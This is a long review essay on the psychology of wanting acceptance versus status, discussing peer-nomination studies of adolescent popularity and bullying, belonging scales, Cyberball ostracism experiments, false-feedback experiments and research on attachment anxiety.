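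Anderson, Kraus and colleagues also followed people for longer and found that their well-being rose and fell with their standing among their peers. This makes it more likely that status affects well-being, though people who become happier may also become easier to respect.

The best evidence on whether acceptance or self-esteem comes first is from schoolchildren. Reitz, Motti-Stefanidi and Asendorpf (2016) found that pupils whose classmates liked them went on to have higher self-esteem, but high self-esteem did not lead classmates to like them more.

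## Being liked and being popular among adolescents

Adults who fill in questionnaires about acceptance and respect can only report what they think others think of them. In schools, researchers can ask the others directly, because pupils spend most of the school week with the same twenty or thirty classmates, who can all say whom they like and who is popular. A pupil's score depends only on classmates' opinions, so pupils who overestimate how liked or popular they are don't raise their own scores.

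### Two scores from the same classmates

The method needs only four questions. In *Defending is a Balancing Act*, pupils named the classmates they liked most, the classmates they liked least, the most popular and the least popular. They could name as many as they wanted. The researchers then gave each pupil two scores:

- *Likeability*, or "social preference", is the number of classmates who named the pupil as most liked minus the number who named the pupil as least liked.
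- *Popularity* is the number who named the pupil as most popular minus the number who named the pupil as least popular.

They also adjusted both scores for class size, since a pupil in a large class can collect more votes.

Subtracting "like least" nominations from "like most" nominations loses some information. Suppose ten classmates like Anna most and ten like her least, while nobody names Ben. Both score zero, although Anna has plenty of friends and Ben may have none. Gorman (2011) therefore treats liking and disliking as partly independent, and does the same for popularity and unpopularity. Other researchers ask pupils to rate every classmate on a scale. They learn more about Ben this way, but Anna's average still doesn't show that her classmates disagree about her.

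The terms in this research can be misleading. Older papers often use "status" for both acceptance and popularity scores, and some use "sociometric popularity" to mean being liked, so a finding about popularity may concern acceptance. Wiertsema, Vrijen and colleagues (2023) still use "status" broadly in *Bullying perpetration and social status in the peer group*, counting both acceptance and popularity as facets of it.

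### How liking and popularity come apart

Young children hardly distinguish being liked from being popular. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein, whom Nussbaum interviewed in *Status Check*, says that when asked what popularity is, they talk about the children they like most. The difference appears around adolescence.

Being liked and being popular overlap among adolescents, but never completely. Garandeau and Lansu (2019), in *Why does decreased likeability not deter adolescent bullying perpetrators?*, studied 1,035 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 17, who rated how much they liked each classmate and how popular they found each one. The two scores correlated at 0.60, so popular pupils tended to be well liked too. Prinstein says that about 30 per cent of young people with high status are also very likeable. This percentage does not necessarily indicate a weaker connection, because it depends on the cutoffs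 for "high status" and "very likeable", which he does not specify.

*Peer Status as a Potential Risk or Protective Factor* reports that a 2020 meta-analysis by Van den Berg, Lansu and Cillessen found a weaker correlation between being liked and being popular for girls than for boys, but only among older adolescents. One explanation is that older pupils expect girls to be nice and boys to be dominant, so a girl loses more affection than a boy does for being dominant.

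Bullying separates the scores much more sharply. Garandeau and Lansu asked pupils which classmates bullied others. The more classmates named a pupil, the more popular that pupil tended to be (a correlation of 0.26) and the less well liked (−0.27). These correlations understate the difference, because popular pupils also tend to be well liked, and this partly hides both links. Among pupils who are equally well liked, the correlation between bullying and popularity works out at

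(0.26 − 0.60 × (−0.27)) / √((1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.27²)) ≈ 0.55

Among equally popular pupils, the same calculation gives about −0.55 for bullying and likeability.

This two-way separation is the strongest kind of evidence against a single factor. If popularity and liking were both noisy measures of one general good opinion, bullying should go with lower scores on both. In the adult survey that measured narcissism, status and acceptance had clearly opposite links to it only after the researchers held the other score constant, whereas the opposite links to bullying appear without any controls. Not every outcome divides like this. Pupils whom classmates named as victims of bullying were less popular (−0.54) and less well liked (−0.48).

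The result is less useful here because popularity does not always mean respect. The questions don't define "popular", and pupils understand it differently. One boy whom Nussbaum quotes thinks "it just means that everyone knows who you are", while a girl mentions having many friends and the right shoes. A pupil could be popular because classmates admire her skill (prestige), fear her (dominance) or simply notice her (visibility), and the score mixes all three. Bullying may therefore separate liking only from dominance and leave it as closely linked to admiration as ever. The same classmates also name both the bullies and the popular pupils, and some of them may think that pushing people around is part of being popular.

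Researchers could add a question about whose opinion pupils respect, to test whether being liked is distinct from being respected, as it is from being popular. If bullies were popular but not respected, the Dutch result would provide little evidence about status in the sense of freely given deference.

### When pupils have to choose

Even if classmates clearly distinguish being liked from being popular, a pupil might want popularity only as a way to be liked. LaFontana and Cillessen (2010) tested how much young people want popularity by giving 1,013 participants, aged 6 to 22, a series of social dilemmas in which it conflicted with friendship, personal achievement, following rules, helping others or romance. For example, a participant might have to choose between accepting an invitation from the popular crowd and keeping a promise to an old friend.

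Participants gave popularity more priority in early adolescence than before or after, and boys cared about it more than girls did. Making people choose between things has an advantage over asking how much they want each one, because a child who wants them all still has to pick.

A child who gives up a friend to become popular may still want popularity only for the sake of having friends, because a twelve-year-old may expect it to bring five new friends in place of the old one. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask children whether they would choose popularity if it meant never being close to anybody again. The age pattern is also inconclusive. A motive can strengthen at puberty, as sexual desire does, but early adolescence is also when many children move to a larger school and have to find a place among strangers.

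Garandeau and Lansu asked pupils to rate the importance of being liked and of being popular separately, on a six-point scale. Being liked averaged 4.70 and being popular 3.69. Boys, older pupils and pupils who bullied leaned more towards popularity than others did. The age difference does not match the early peak that LaFontana and Cillessen found, perhaps because rating two goals is different from sacrificing one for the other.

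In Garandeau and Lansu's statistical model, a boy of average age whom half the class calls a bully would still rate being liked as about 0.4 points more important than being popular. The gap is smaller than for most boys, but it makes saying that bullies "favour" popularity also a little misleading. Bullying, age, sex and victimization together explained only 5 per cent of the differences in how pupils weighed the two goals.

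Misjudging how classmates feel doesn't seem to explain why someone who cares about being liked would keep bullying. Garandeau and Lansu found that bullies were no more likely than others to overestimate how much their classmates liked them. In a second study, 601 pupils read stories about bullying and judged how likely it was that classmates had disliked the bully beforehand. Pupils who bullied others rated this as somewhat more likely than other pupils did, perhaps because they believe they have no affection to lose.

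Supporters of the belonging view could use this second finding to defend it. A boy who thinks nobody will ever like him might settle for popularity as the closest he can get to acceptance. If so, he should care less about popularity once he feels accepted, but neither study tested that.

There is better evidence that the two wants lead to different behaviour. Garandeau and Lansu cite research by Li and Wright in which adolescents who wanted popularity reported more relational aggression, such as spreading rumours or excluding someone, while those who wanted to be liked reported less. Ojanen and Findley-Van Nostrand found that, over time, young people who wanted status in their relationships became more relationally aggressive, while those who wanted closeness became less physically aggressive. If all of them simply wanted approval, it is less obvious why one goal should go with more aggression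 and the other with less. Someone who believes in a single drive can answer that these young people have learned different ways to satisfy it.

Other people may also teach adolescents which kind of approval to pursue. *Pressured to climb the social ladder* measured aggression that adolescents used to become popular, both face to face and online. They used more of it if their parents and friends pressed them to be popular, and less if the pressure was to be well liked. Both links are correlations, and aggressive adolescents may choose ambitious friends, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every difference in what pupils want is innate.

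Wanting popularity also differs from having it. In Garandeau and Lansu's data, the importance that pupils gave to popularity correlated at only 0.27 with how popular they were. *Aggressive effects of prioritizing popularity in early adolescence* (Ha, Mayeux and colleagues, 2013) likewise found the two distinct among 288 Dutch 14-year-olds. *Behavioral Correlates of Prioritizing Popularity in Adolescence* (Van den Broek, Deutz and colleagues) examined 314 Dutch pupils with an average age of nearly 17. The combination of being popular and valuing popularity was strongly associated with antisocial and risky behaviour, but not with helpfulness. Some of the apparent effect of popularity may therefore come from how much a pupil wants to keep it.

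### Do adults who want acceptance also want status?

Questionnaires that ask adults what they want can help us understand popularity among teenagers. The Need to Belong Scale measures how strongly people want acceptance. *Construct Validity of the Need to Belong Scale* (Leary, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) reports nine studies showing that this desire is related to extraversion and to wanting company, but distinct from both. For example, someone who loves parties may not care much what the other guests think of them.

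The Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, which Neel, Kenrick and colleagues (2016) used in *Individual Differences in Fundamental Social Motives*, covers motives ranging from avoiding disease to caring for relatives. *Fundamental Social Motives and Perception* (Sacco, Brown and Lustgraaf, 2016) lists its eleven scales, which include three for affiliation (working in groups, worry about exclusion, and independence) and a separate one for status.

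The worry about exclusion is close to what the Need to Belong Scale measures. Moshkforoush's *Correlations of Fundamental Social Motives with Personality Measures and Life History Variables* repeated part of the 2016 research and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two, similar to the original result. The repeat had only 34 participants, and each answered one of two sets of additional questionnaires, so the correlation is based on about half of them.

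The status scale is harder to interpret. One of its statements, which PsyPost quotes in an article on a study of 42 countries, is about wanting others to respect one's rank. A person could agree with it because they want respect, rank or both.

Mahadevan and colleagues compared the two wants in a survey of 680 adults, using ten statements for each, such as "Above all, I want to be accepted." The desires for acceptance and for status correlated at 0.45, compared with 0.63 between feeling accepted and feeling respected. The scales for the two desires had reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.86, so they should have correlated at about 0.88 if they measured a single want. Correcting for random noise raises the correlation between the desires only to about 0.51, which means they share roughly a quarter of their variation.

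Garandeau and Lansu also found a correlation of 0.45 between wanting to be liked and wanting to be popular among their Dutch pupils. But they measured each with a single question, which tends to be noisier than a ten-item scale, so the true overlap may be greater among adolescents than among adults.

A correlation of about 0.5 shows that the scales measure different things, but it is consistent with all three views. The belonging view and Byrnes's theory both predict some overlap without requiring a perfect match, and two separate motives could be correlated for some other reason. Hunger and thirst, for example, are separate drives, but people who exercise a lot feel more of both.

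A low score also does not show that someone lacks the motive. People may hide a desire for status, or say they hardly care about something because they already have plenty of it. Mahadevan and colleagues' survey gives little support to the second explanation, since people who felt more accepted wanted acceptance only very slightly less (−0.08), and people who felt more respected wanted status slightly more (0.16).

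Scales like these are also more useful for measuring how people differ than for finding what they have in common. Everyone needs air about equally, so a questionnaire about the desire for air would probably correlate with nothing. If most people had an equally strong desire for respect, a correlation between two scales would be a poor way to discover it. A more direct way is to take respect or acceptance away from people and see how they react.

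## Experiments that take away acceptance, respect or both

The usual way to take acceptance away from people in a laboratory is a computer game called Cyberball. It produces ostracism, which means being ignored and excluded, and it takes only a few minutes:

1. A participant sits down at a computer, supposedly to play catch online with two strangers. In fact the program controls both strangers.
2. Whenever the participant gets the ball, he or she clicks on one of the other players to throw it.
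3. Some participants get the ball about a third of the time. Others get it once or twice at the start and then never again, while the two strangers go on throwing to each other.
4. Everyone then answers questions about how they felt during the game.

The questions cover four needs that the psychologist Kipling Williams thinks ostracism threatens: belonging, self-esteem, control (a sense of some influence over events) and meaningful existence (a sense that one matters and isn't invisible). In one of the first studies, Williams and two students had 1,486 people from 62 countries play the game online. He recalls in Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion* that the excluded players reported unusually low levels of all four and were also sad and angry.

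*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies with a total of 11,869 participants. On the first measure after the game, excluded participants scored on average 1.36 standard deviations worse than included ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded participant did worse than about 91 per cent of the included ones. On the last measure, typically taken about five minutes after the game, the difference was still 0.76 standard deviations. In the 19 studies that used the most standard version of the game and asked about the four needs straight afterwards, the difference was 2.05, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

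The effect did not depend reliably on participants' sex, age or country. But the average participant was about 20, and only about 3 per cent of the studies came from Asia, while the rest came from the United States and other Western countries. Cyberball studies therefore provide only limited evidence about whether people everywhere need acceptance.

A later meta-analysis, *Affective and cognitive impact of social overinclusion* (2023), combined 22 studies of players who got more than their fair share of throws. The extra throws improved their mood only slightly, whereas losing throws seems to matter much more.

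### Exclusion by computers and enemies

In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) told some participants that they were playing against a computer. When excluded, these participants felt about as bad as those who thought that real people were ignoring them. In a second experiment, exclusion was about as unpleasant even for participants who were told that the other players were following a script and so had not chosen to leave them out.

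In *The KKK won't let me play*, Gonsalkorale and Williams (2007) tested whether exclusion hurts less when people despise the group excluding them. Being ignored by members of a despised group lowered the four needs as much as being ignored by members of a rival group or of one's own. *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?* repeated the experiment, pooled the results with the original ones, and again found that being ignored by a despised group did not hurt significantly less.

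In Van Beest and Williams (2006), players lost money when they received the ball. Participants disliked being left out even when it saved them money. *Cyberbomb* (Van Beest, Williams and Van Dijk, 2011), a paper about exclusion from a "death game", cites this result as another sign of how hard it is to make ostracism painless.

"About as bad" is a rough comparison in some of these experiments. The two by Zadro and colleagues had only 62 and 77 participants in the meta-analysis, too few to detect a modest difference between being excluded by a computer and by a person. Circumstances can also matter. Across 52 experiments that varied something besides exclusion, Hartgerink and colleagues found that the added factor changed the first measure by an average of 0.46 standard deviations in the predicted direction, though selective publication may have inflated this figure.

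People react even to exclusion that should not matter to them. In *Ostracism*, Williams (2007) attributes this to a reflex that detects the threat before people consider who is ignoring them or why. In the experiments in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, excluded participants learned before they left the laboratory that the exclusion was staged, but several hours later they still rated the experience more negatively than included participants did.

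Such a reflex makes Cyberball less informative about motives than the size of the effect suggests. A computer program can't dislike anyone, and few people want a lasting bond with a member of the Ku Klux Klan, so exclusion by either should not threaten the need to belong as Baumeister and Leary define it. It should not threaten the desire for status either, because a program can't respect anyone and the Klan's admiration would embarrass most people. Perhaps people respond to the mere sight of being left out, much as they flinch at a spider in a film. The flinch shows that spiders once mattered to human survival. The reaction to Cyberball may likewise show that exclusion did, but it does not show whether that was because exclusion meant losing friends, losing standing or both.

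### Being ignored signals both dislike and low standing

Suppose two colleagues play cards every lunchtime and never deal Felix in. They may not like him, or they may think he isn't worth bothering with. If he feels hurt, we can't tell from that alone which of these he minds. Cyberball has the same problem, because players who never throw someone the ball treat that person as both unwanted and unimportant.

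The questions do not separate acceptance from respect either. In a questionnaire Williams published in 2009, one of the self-esteem statements is about feeling liked, and the statements about meaningful existence include feeling important and useful. Someone who cared only about respect, or only about affection, could therefore score low on several needs.

The four needs also do not always fall together. In *Rapid heartbeat, but dry palms*, a study of about 50 people, exclusion reduced control most, reduced belonging less, and had no reliable effect on self-esteem. In *Effects of experimental ostracism on cortisol, autonomic regulation, and affective states*, a study of adolescents and self-injury that used a real ball, belonging fell by 1.12 standard deviations and self-esteem hardly changed (0.03). If self-esteem is a gauge of acceptance, as sociometer theory holds, it should have fallen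 in both studies. But both were small, and the first had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect on self-esteem as large as the one it observed. Control may have fallen only because a player without the ball has nothing to do.

In *Ostracism in everyday life* (2012), 40 adults kept a diary for two weeks and described each time they felt ostracized. Most episodes involved people of equal status. If ostracism were chiefly a signal of rank, one might have expected it to come mainly from superiors. But ostracism by an equal may still concern status, because someone who stops answering an equal's messages may be suggesting that they are no longer equals.

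The obvious remedy is to ask excluded participants separate questions about how much the other players respected them and liked them. Hartgerink and colleagues did not treat felt status as a separate outcome. Their categories distinguish the four needs from other feelings and from behaviour towards people, so their pooled figures cannot show whether exclusion lowers felt status more or less than felt acceptance.

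Another approach is to give people a flattering reason for their exclusion. Carter-Sowell and colleagues (2010) compared ostracism for being superior to the others with ostracism for being inferior. If exclusion hurts mainly because it implies low standing, the flattering reason should remove most of the hurt. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "strides for belonging trump strides for superiority". This favours belonging as the more important want in that situation, but it doesn't show that people want superiority only for the sake of belonging. Beating two strangers at something is also only a small part of what status means in ordinary life.

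### Wanted as a member, wanted as a leader

To separate acceptance from status, an experimenter has to change each while holding the other constant. Mahadevan and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments failed to do this. For example, when Leary and colleagues introduced sociometer theory in 1995, they asked people to imagine events that supposedly varied in how much acceptance or rejection they involved. The events included dropping out of college and getting a bad evaluation from a boss, which threaten respect at least as much as affection.

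Koch and Shepperd (2008) tried to compare the effects of competence and acceptance on self-esteem. Participants learned how competent they were from a single computer-generated score, and how accepted they were from a friend's ratings. Those ratings covered admiration, respect and pride, so "acceptance" included a good deal of status. Bad news from a friend is also likely to hurt more than bad news from a machine, whatever the news is about.

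Leary, Cottrell and Phillips (2001) gave participants false feedback about how desirable they were as a member of a group, which stood for acceptance, and as its leader, which stood for dominance. The feedback about leadership affected self-esteem, which the original version of sociometer theory does not easily explain.

A group can hardly want someone as its leader without having that person in the group, though it can want members without wanting them to lead. Participants who heard that they would make a good leader therefore also heard that they had a place in the group. If they felt better about themselves, they may have enjoyed the higher position, or they may simply have felt more certain that the group would keep them.

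The two kinds of feedback also differed in how much was at stake. A group has many members but usually only one leader, so most people expect not to lead and lose little when someone else is chosen. Hearing that nobody wants you in the group is much worse. If rejection as a member has the larger effect, this difference in stakes may explain it, rather than people caring more about acceptance than about status. Leadership is also a kind of rank, and a person can have plenty of respect without it.

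### Crossing status with acceptance

Mahadevan and colleagues designed two experiments to avoid these problems. They told students at a British university that a test called the Bradford-French Social Value Inventory could predict how much respect and how much affection a person would receive in life. The test was fake. To make it convincing, the researchers had students read a bogus journal article about it, sign a form that released their data to the test's owners and then answer 90 questions, many of them taken from real tests of intelligence and emotional skill.

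The computer then gave each student two randomly chosen scores. One put the student's potential for status at either the 89th or the 36th percentile of young adults in the country. The other put potential for acceptance at either the 91st or the 34th. Both low scores were above the 30th percentile because students in a pilot study had found scores below that hard to believe.

Students read several paragraphs explaining each score. Those with a high status score read that people would respect them, value their ideas and admire their talents. Those with a low status score read that people would overlook them and might think them inept. Students with a high acceptance score read that people would enjoy their company and feel warmly towards them, while those with a low acceptance score read that people would avoid them and find them cold.

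The researchers assigned the two scores separately, so roughly a quarter of the students learned that they would be like Felix, another quarter that they would be like Nora, and the rest that they would have both status and acceptance or neither. The feedback worked as intended. In the second experiment, students who got a high score for status rated their potential for it 1.84 points higher on an 8-point scale than those who got a low score, and the difference for acceptance was the same. In both experiments, feedback about one did not significantly change what students expected of the other.

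The first experiment had 104 participants and measured self-esteem and narcissism with adapted versions of standard questionnaires. The second had 259 and measured each trait with a single question. In the table, partial eta squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that the feedback explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Outcome | High and low status | Partial eta squared | High and low acceptance | Partial eta squared |
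|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem, first experiment (1 to 7) | 5.35 and 4.54 | 0.10 | 5.22 and 4.61 | 0.04 |
| Self-esteem, second experiment (1 to 8) | 5.87 and 4.16 | 0.26 | 5.52 and 4.43 | 0.14 |
| Narcissism, first experiment (1 to 8) | 4.01 and 3.61 | 0.05 | 3.91 and 3.67 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Narcissism, second experiment (1 to 8) | 4.19 and 3.79 | 0.02 | 3.73 and 4.22 | 0.03 |

Higher scores for status and for acceptance each raised self-esteem in both experiments. Only higher status raised narcissism. Surveys by the same team found the same pattern, but assertive or cheerful people could have produced it there by rating themselves highly on everything. That cannot explain the experimental results, because the researchers assigned the feedback at random.

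The narcissism result is less solid than it looks. In the first experiment, status raised narcissism by 0.40 points and acceptance raised it by 0.24. Only the status effect was statistically significant, but with about 50 people on each side of each comparison, the gap between the two effects could easily be chance. The contrast is clearer in the second experiment, where acceptance *lowered* narcissism. But that experiment measured narcissism by asking students to place themselves between "humble" and "narcissistic", and their answers correlated at only 0.36 with the questionnaire used in the first. A student who has just read that others will see her as unfriendly and cold might well choose the less flattering end of that scale without feeling any more superior.

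### What the crossed feedback says about derivation

The self-esteem results bear more directly on whether people want status only for the sake of acceptance. Students with a high status score and a low acceptance score learned that others would admire them but not accept them. If status matters only because it brings acceptance, the high status score should not have raised these students' self-esteem, since they knew it would not bring them acceptance.

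It was not worthless. Average self-esteem in the four groups of the second experiment was:

| | Low acceptance | High acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Low status** | 3.94 | 4.37 |
| **High status** | 4.94 | 6.87 |

Among students who expected others to dislike them, the promise of respect still raised self-esteem by a full point. Defenders of the belonging view will find this harder to explain than boasting or refusing to ask for help. They can suppose that people who do those things want acceptance from some other audience, but they cannot easily suppose that here, because the feedback was about how people in general would treat the student.

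Their first reply is that self-esteem may respond to respect automatically, even when a person knows it won't lead to acceptance, because in the human past it usually did. That is possible, but it would still mean that respect now affects people directly, whatever the response evolved for. Their second reply is that students may not have believed everything they read. Someone who learns that everybody will admire him may still hope that a few of them will come to like him. But when the researchers checked, students with high status scores did not expect more acceptance than the rest. If anything, they expected slightly less in both experiments.

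Status and acceptance also each added more when the other was high. High status added 1.00 point for students with low acceptance but 2.50 for students with high acceptance. High acceptance added 1.93 points for students with high status but only 0.43 for those with low status, too little to rule out chance. If respect and affection were interchangeable ways of meeting one need, we would expect the second to add less once a student had the first, but it added more. However, the first experiment found no such interaction, and the result may simply mean that bad news about one spoils a person's mood so thoroughly that good news about the other can't repair it.

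Byrnes's theory does not clearly predict either pattern, because it specifies little about how the effects of respect and affection should combine. If both contribute to one reward signal, both should raise self-esteem, and they did.

### Are predictions anything like real respect or rejection?

The students in these experiments only read forecasts about their lives; nobody actually respected, liked or rejected them. Such a forecast differs from being shunned because it comes from a test, concerns people one has not met yet, and may leave time to prove it wrong. After the researchers had explained the deception, they saw no sign of distress in any participant from the first experiment. One would not expect this if a few minutes of fake feedback came close to the experience of being shunned.

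Different methods of exclusion can also produce different feelings. *It is More than Thought that Counts* notes that rejection can at first cause emotional numbness, while Cyberball usually causes distress. A method that works through predictions may not affect people in the same way as one that works through what others do in front of them.

The forecasts also gave students information about themselves that didn't depend on other people's opinions. The status score was supposedly based on an intelligence test, so a low score suggested that they were not very clever. That might make anyone who values being good at things feel worse, even with nobody else around. Self-determination theorists would call this a threat to competence. The same objection applies to acceptance, since a low score suggested poor emotional skills, but students admitted to university for their academic ability may be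 especially sensitive about intelligence. That could be why status had the larger effect on self-esteem in both experiments, even though the two kinds of feedback changed students' expectations equally in the second.

Finally, both scores were percentiles, which are ranks. A student at the 91st percentile for acceptance learned that people would like her and that she would be liked more than nine out of ten others. Some of her pleasure may have come from ranking near the top. To remove this effect, researchers could tell participants that others will like or respect them, without comparing them to anyone, and check whether the results are the same.

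Real groups would make a better test than forecasts. Researchers could have strangers work together, then tell each one, falsely, how the others had voted on whom they wanted to spend a break with and whose judgement they trusted. Nobody would have to be chosen as leader, so a person could win one vote and lose the other, and both the respect and the rejection would come from people they had just worked with.

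### What people do after being ignored or rejected

Changes in self-esteem show that news about status or acceptance affects people, but not what they then try to get. If exclusion sets off a search for acceptance, excluded people should behave in ways that make others like them, and some do. In 2000 Williams, Cheung and Choi also found that participants excluded in Cyberball were more likely to go along with a new group's wrong answers. Agreeing with people who are plainly wrong is a poor way to earn their respect, so this looks more like a bid for acceptance than for status.

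Other excluded people seek status symbols. Lee and Shrum (2012), in *Conspicuous Consumption versus Charitable Behavior in Response to Social Exclusion*, compared being ignored with being explicitly rejected. In four studies, people who had been ignored became keener on conspicuous consumption, or buying products that others will notice, while people who had been rejected became more willing to help and to donate. They argue that being ignored threatens people's sense of power and meaningful existence, that rejection threatens their self-esteem and sense of belonging, and that people then try to restore what they have lost.

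This may not be good evidence for two motives, because it is doubtful that each kind of exclusion takes away only acceptance or only respect. *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* argues that being ignored is likely to threaten all four needs, because it involves no acknowledgement at all. The Cyberball studies support this, since their participants were ignored, not rejected, and typically reported less belonging, self-esteem and control.

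The motive behind the purchases is unclear too. Someone who has been ignored may want an expensive watch to gain respect, or just to be noticed. *Is Conspicuous Consumption Influenced by Cyber-Ostracism?* considers another possibility, that exclusion online weakens people's sense of control, which may in turn affect what they buy. And someone who believes in a single drive for approval could say that ignored people first have to get attention, while rejected people have to change others' minds, so they use different strategies.

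### Insecure people who want status

The most recent evidence concerns attachment anxiety, a lasting fear that the people one loves do not really love one back. *Anxious aspirations* (Gąsiorowska, Folwarczny and Otterbring, 2026) reports six preregistered studies with 4,456 participants in five countries. People higher in attachment anxiety strove more for status. In an experiment, people led to feel this anxiety wanted high-status cars and houses more than a comparison group did. According to the preprint, the comparison group had been led to feel avoidant, or uncomfortable with closeness, so some of the difference could come from avoidance reducing the desire.

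Gąsiorowska and colleagues think that anxious people seek status to make up for insecure relationships, and do so by competing with rivals of their own sex. They found that more anxious people felt more of this rivalry, and that people who felt more of it had a stronger desire for status. When the researchers increased or reduced the rivalry experimentally, the effect of anxiety on the desire for high-status possessions rose or fell with it. They also say that rivalry explains the link and materialism does not, but an analysis in the supplement to *Anxious Aspirations* found significant indirect effects through both.

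At first sight, this is what the belonging view predicts. People who are unsure they are loved pursue status, presumably because they expect it to make them more lovable or harder to leave. If so, reassurance should make people want status less, and those who are completely secure should want little of it.

The same findings fit two separate motives that affect each other. People who are short of sleep tend to eat more, even though they don't eat in order to sleep. Insecurity could likewise strengthen a desire for status that exists anyway. A romantic rival, for instance, threatens to take a person's partner and also to outdo that person, so someone who is always watching for rivals has two reasons to compete. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know how much secure people want status, not just that insecure people want it more. The relationship between insecurity and striving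 for status is also weak. In a pilot study of 386 Polish adults, attachment anxiety and avoidance together explained only 2.6 per cent of the differences in how much people strove for status.

For anyone who defines status as freely given respect, a result in the supplement matters more than the headline finding. The first study, of adults in the United Kingdom and South Africa, measured striving for status through dominance separately from striving for it through prestige. Attachment anxiety was associated with striving for dominance (a standardised coefficient of 0.28) but not for prestige (−0.05). Insecure participants were more eager than others to get their way by force or intimidation, which is an unlikely way to win love, but they were no more eager to earn respect.

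This counts against the idea that people seek respect because they are afraid of losing their relationships. It is weaker evidence against a milder version of the belonging view, in which people with secure relationships pursue prestige as one of the ordinary ways to keep them.

By contrast, people high in attachment avoidance, who are uncomfortable with closeness, strove less for prestige (−0.33) but about as much as others for dominance (0.03). Byrnes's theory similarly predicts that people who hardly care about being liked will have a weak desire for prestige but not a weak desire for dominance. The match is imperfect, because someone uncomfortable with closeness may still want to be liked from a distance. Another possible explanation is that avoidant people have learned not to expect much admiration and have stopped trying for it.

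## Whether the desire for acceptance can be satisfied and the desire for status cannot

Experiments that take away acceptance or respect show that people dislike losing them, but not whether people can ever have enough. Two desires can both concern other people's opinions and still lead to different behaviour if only one of them can be satisfied. Suppose five colleagues each want three friends in the office. All five can succeed, and then none of them has a reason to compete. If each wants more respect than the group's average, at most four can succeed, and if each wants more than anyone else, only one can. The others will keep trying, so whoever is ahead has to keep trying to stay there.

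A competitive desire can sometimes be satisfied. A man who wants to be a woman's only partner wants something no rival can also have, but he may be content once he has it. Someone who wants to know everything about butterflies may never be content, even though their learning takes no knowledge away from anyone else. An office worker could be satisfied with being the most respected person in the office, as long as nobody caught up and he didn't start comparing himself with experts elsewhere. So whether people can get enough status is a separate question from whether they want more of it than others have.

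### How much acceptance is enough

If people need only a minimum number of relationships to belong, further ones should matter less once they have enough. Beckman's study of older widows fits this idea, because other company mattered only for those without children. So does the finding that players of Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game, mind receiving fewer throws much more than they enjoy receiving extra ones.

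Leary and Gabriel add that people in new romantic relationships often withdraw a little from their same-sex friends, and that even pets and celebrities can partly substitute for relationships with real people. If one bond reduces the desire for others, that desire presumably has a limit. But a new romance also takes time, so people might see their friends less without wanting to see them any less. Researchers would need to ask how much people with a new partner want to see their friends, not only how often they do.

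Questionnaires give the idea less support. In Mahadevan and colleagues' survey of 680 adults, people who felt more accepted wanted acceptance almost as much as those who felt less accepted. But they may have been reporting how much they value acceptance rather than whether they currently want more of it, in the way that someone who has recently eaten can still agree that food is important. The wording may also affect the answers. A similar scale in *Desperately Seeking Status* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2021) includes a statement about wanting "many friends and close relationships". A person who is happy with two close friends might disagree with it and still be miserable without them.

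A desire can return often and still be satisfied each time. People look for food every day, and most of them do not want ever larger meals. Leary and Gabriel call the pursuit of acceptance "relentless" and argue that people can never establish their relational value once and for all. People meet new acquaintances, old friends come to expect different things, and anyone may do something foolish or have an embarrassing secret come out. This shows that people have to keep maintaining acceptance, but not that they can never get enough of it.

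The desire for acceptance can have a limit under Leary and Gabriel's definition, in which people feel accepted when their relational value is as high as they want it to be. The definition doesn't set that level, though, and people who wanted more each time they got more would never feel accepted. Leary and Gabriel also point out that it is often unclear whether people are seeking acceptance or avoiding rejection. Someone could have all the acceptance they want and still worry every day about losing it.

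### When acceptance is competitive

Some kinds of acceptance can't be given to everyone at once. A team may have one vacancy, most people have only one partner at a time, and a friend who spends Saturday with one person can't spend it with somebody else. People who want these kinds of acceptance need others to prefer them to the alternatives, not just like them, so someone who wants only acceptance may compete as fiercely as someone who wants status.

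Competition for a close friendship usually ends when a person gets the friendship she wants. If Nora wants to be her friend Claire's best friend, she doesn't also need to be the best friend of everyone else in the office. Close friendships are scarce because people have limited time and affection, and Nora may not care about ranking above anyone.

Suppose Claire makes a second best friend but still gives Nora as much time, attention and loyalty as before. If Nora doesn't mind, she wanted closeness, but if she does, part of what she wanted was to come first. Many people would probably mind, at least with a romantic partner, though they might also fear eventually being replaced.

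### Does having status make people want more of it?

Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) conclude that having high status strengthens the desire for it. Some of the earlier research they review suggests the same. Blader and Chen (2012) told randomly chosen participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants cared more than a control group did about whether their opponent showed them respect. But they may simply have been playing the part, since people would expect a famous executive to insist on respect.

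In an experiment by Willer (2009), participants played several rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a shared fund. The researcher then told some of them that the group found them highly prestigious and honourable, and others that it found them only moderately so. Participants with high status gave more in the next rounds, while those with moderate status gave less. If people sought status mainly when they lacked it, one would expect the reverse. According to hierometer theory, this could be because people compete less when they doubt they can win. But participants may also have given more out of gratitude, or less because the moderate rating annoyed them.

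People with high status also seem to be more afraid of losing it. Gruenewald and colleagues (2006) had students give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of others. The stress hormone cortisol rose most in those who felt most respected in their dormitory. Pettit, Yong and Spataro (2010) found that people would pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it.

This evidence does not show that the desire for status has no limit. A person who works hard to keep his status, but would do less to raise it, is treating status much as Leary and Gabriel say people treat acceptance, which also has to be maintained. To show that the desire for status differs, researchers would have to find that people who are already secure in high status still put a lot of effort into getting more.

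Questionnaires suggest a small difference between the two desires. In the survey of 680 adults, people who felt more respected had a slightly stronger desire for status. In two studies with 676 participants, Mahadevan and Jordan found that people high in grandiose narcissism, the bold and immodest kind, felt that they had status and still wanted it. Those high in vulnerable narcissism, the withdrawn and insecure kind, wanted both status and inclusion but did not tend to feel that they had either.

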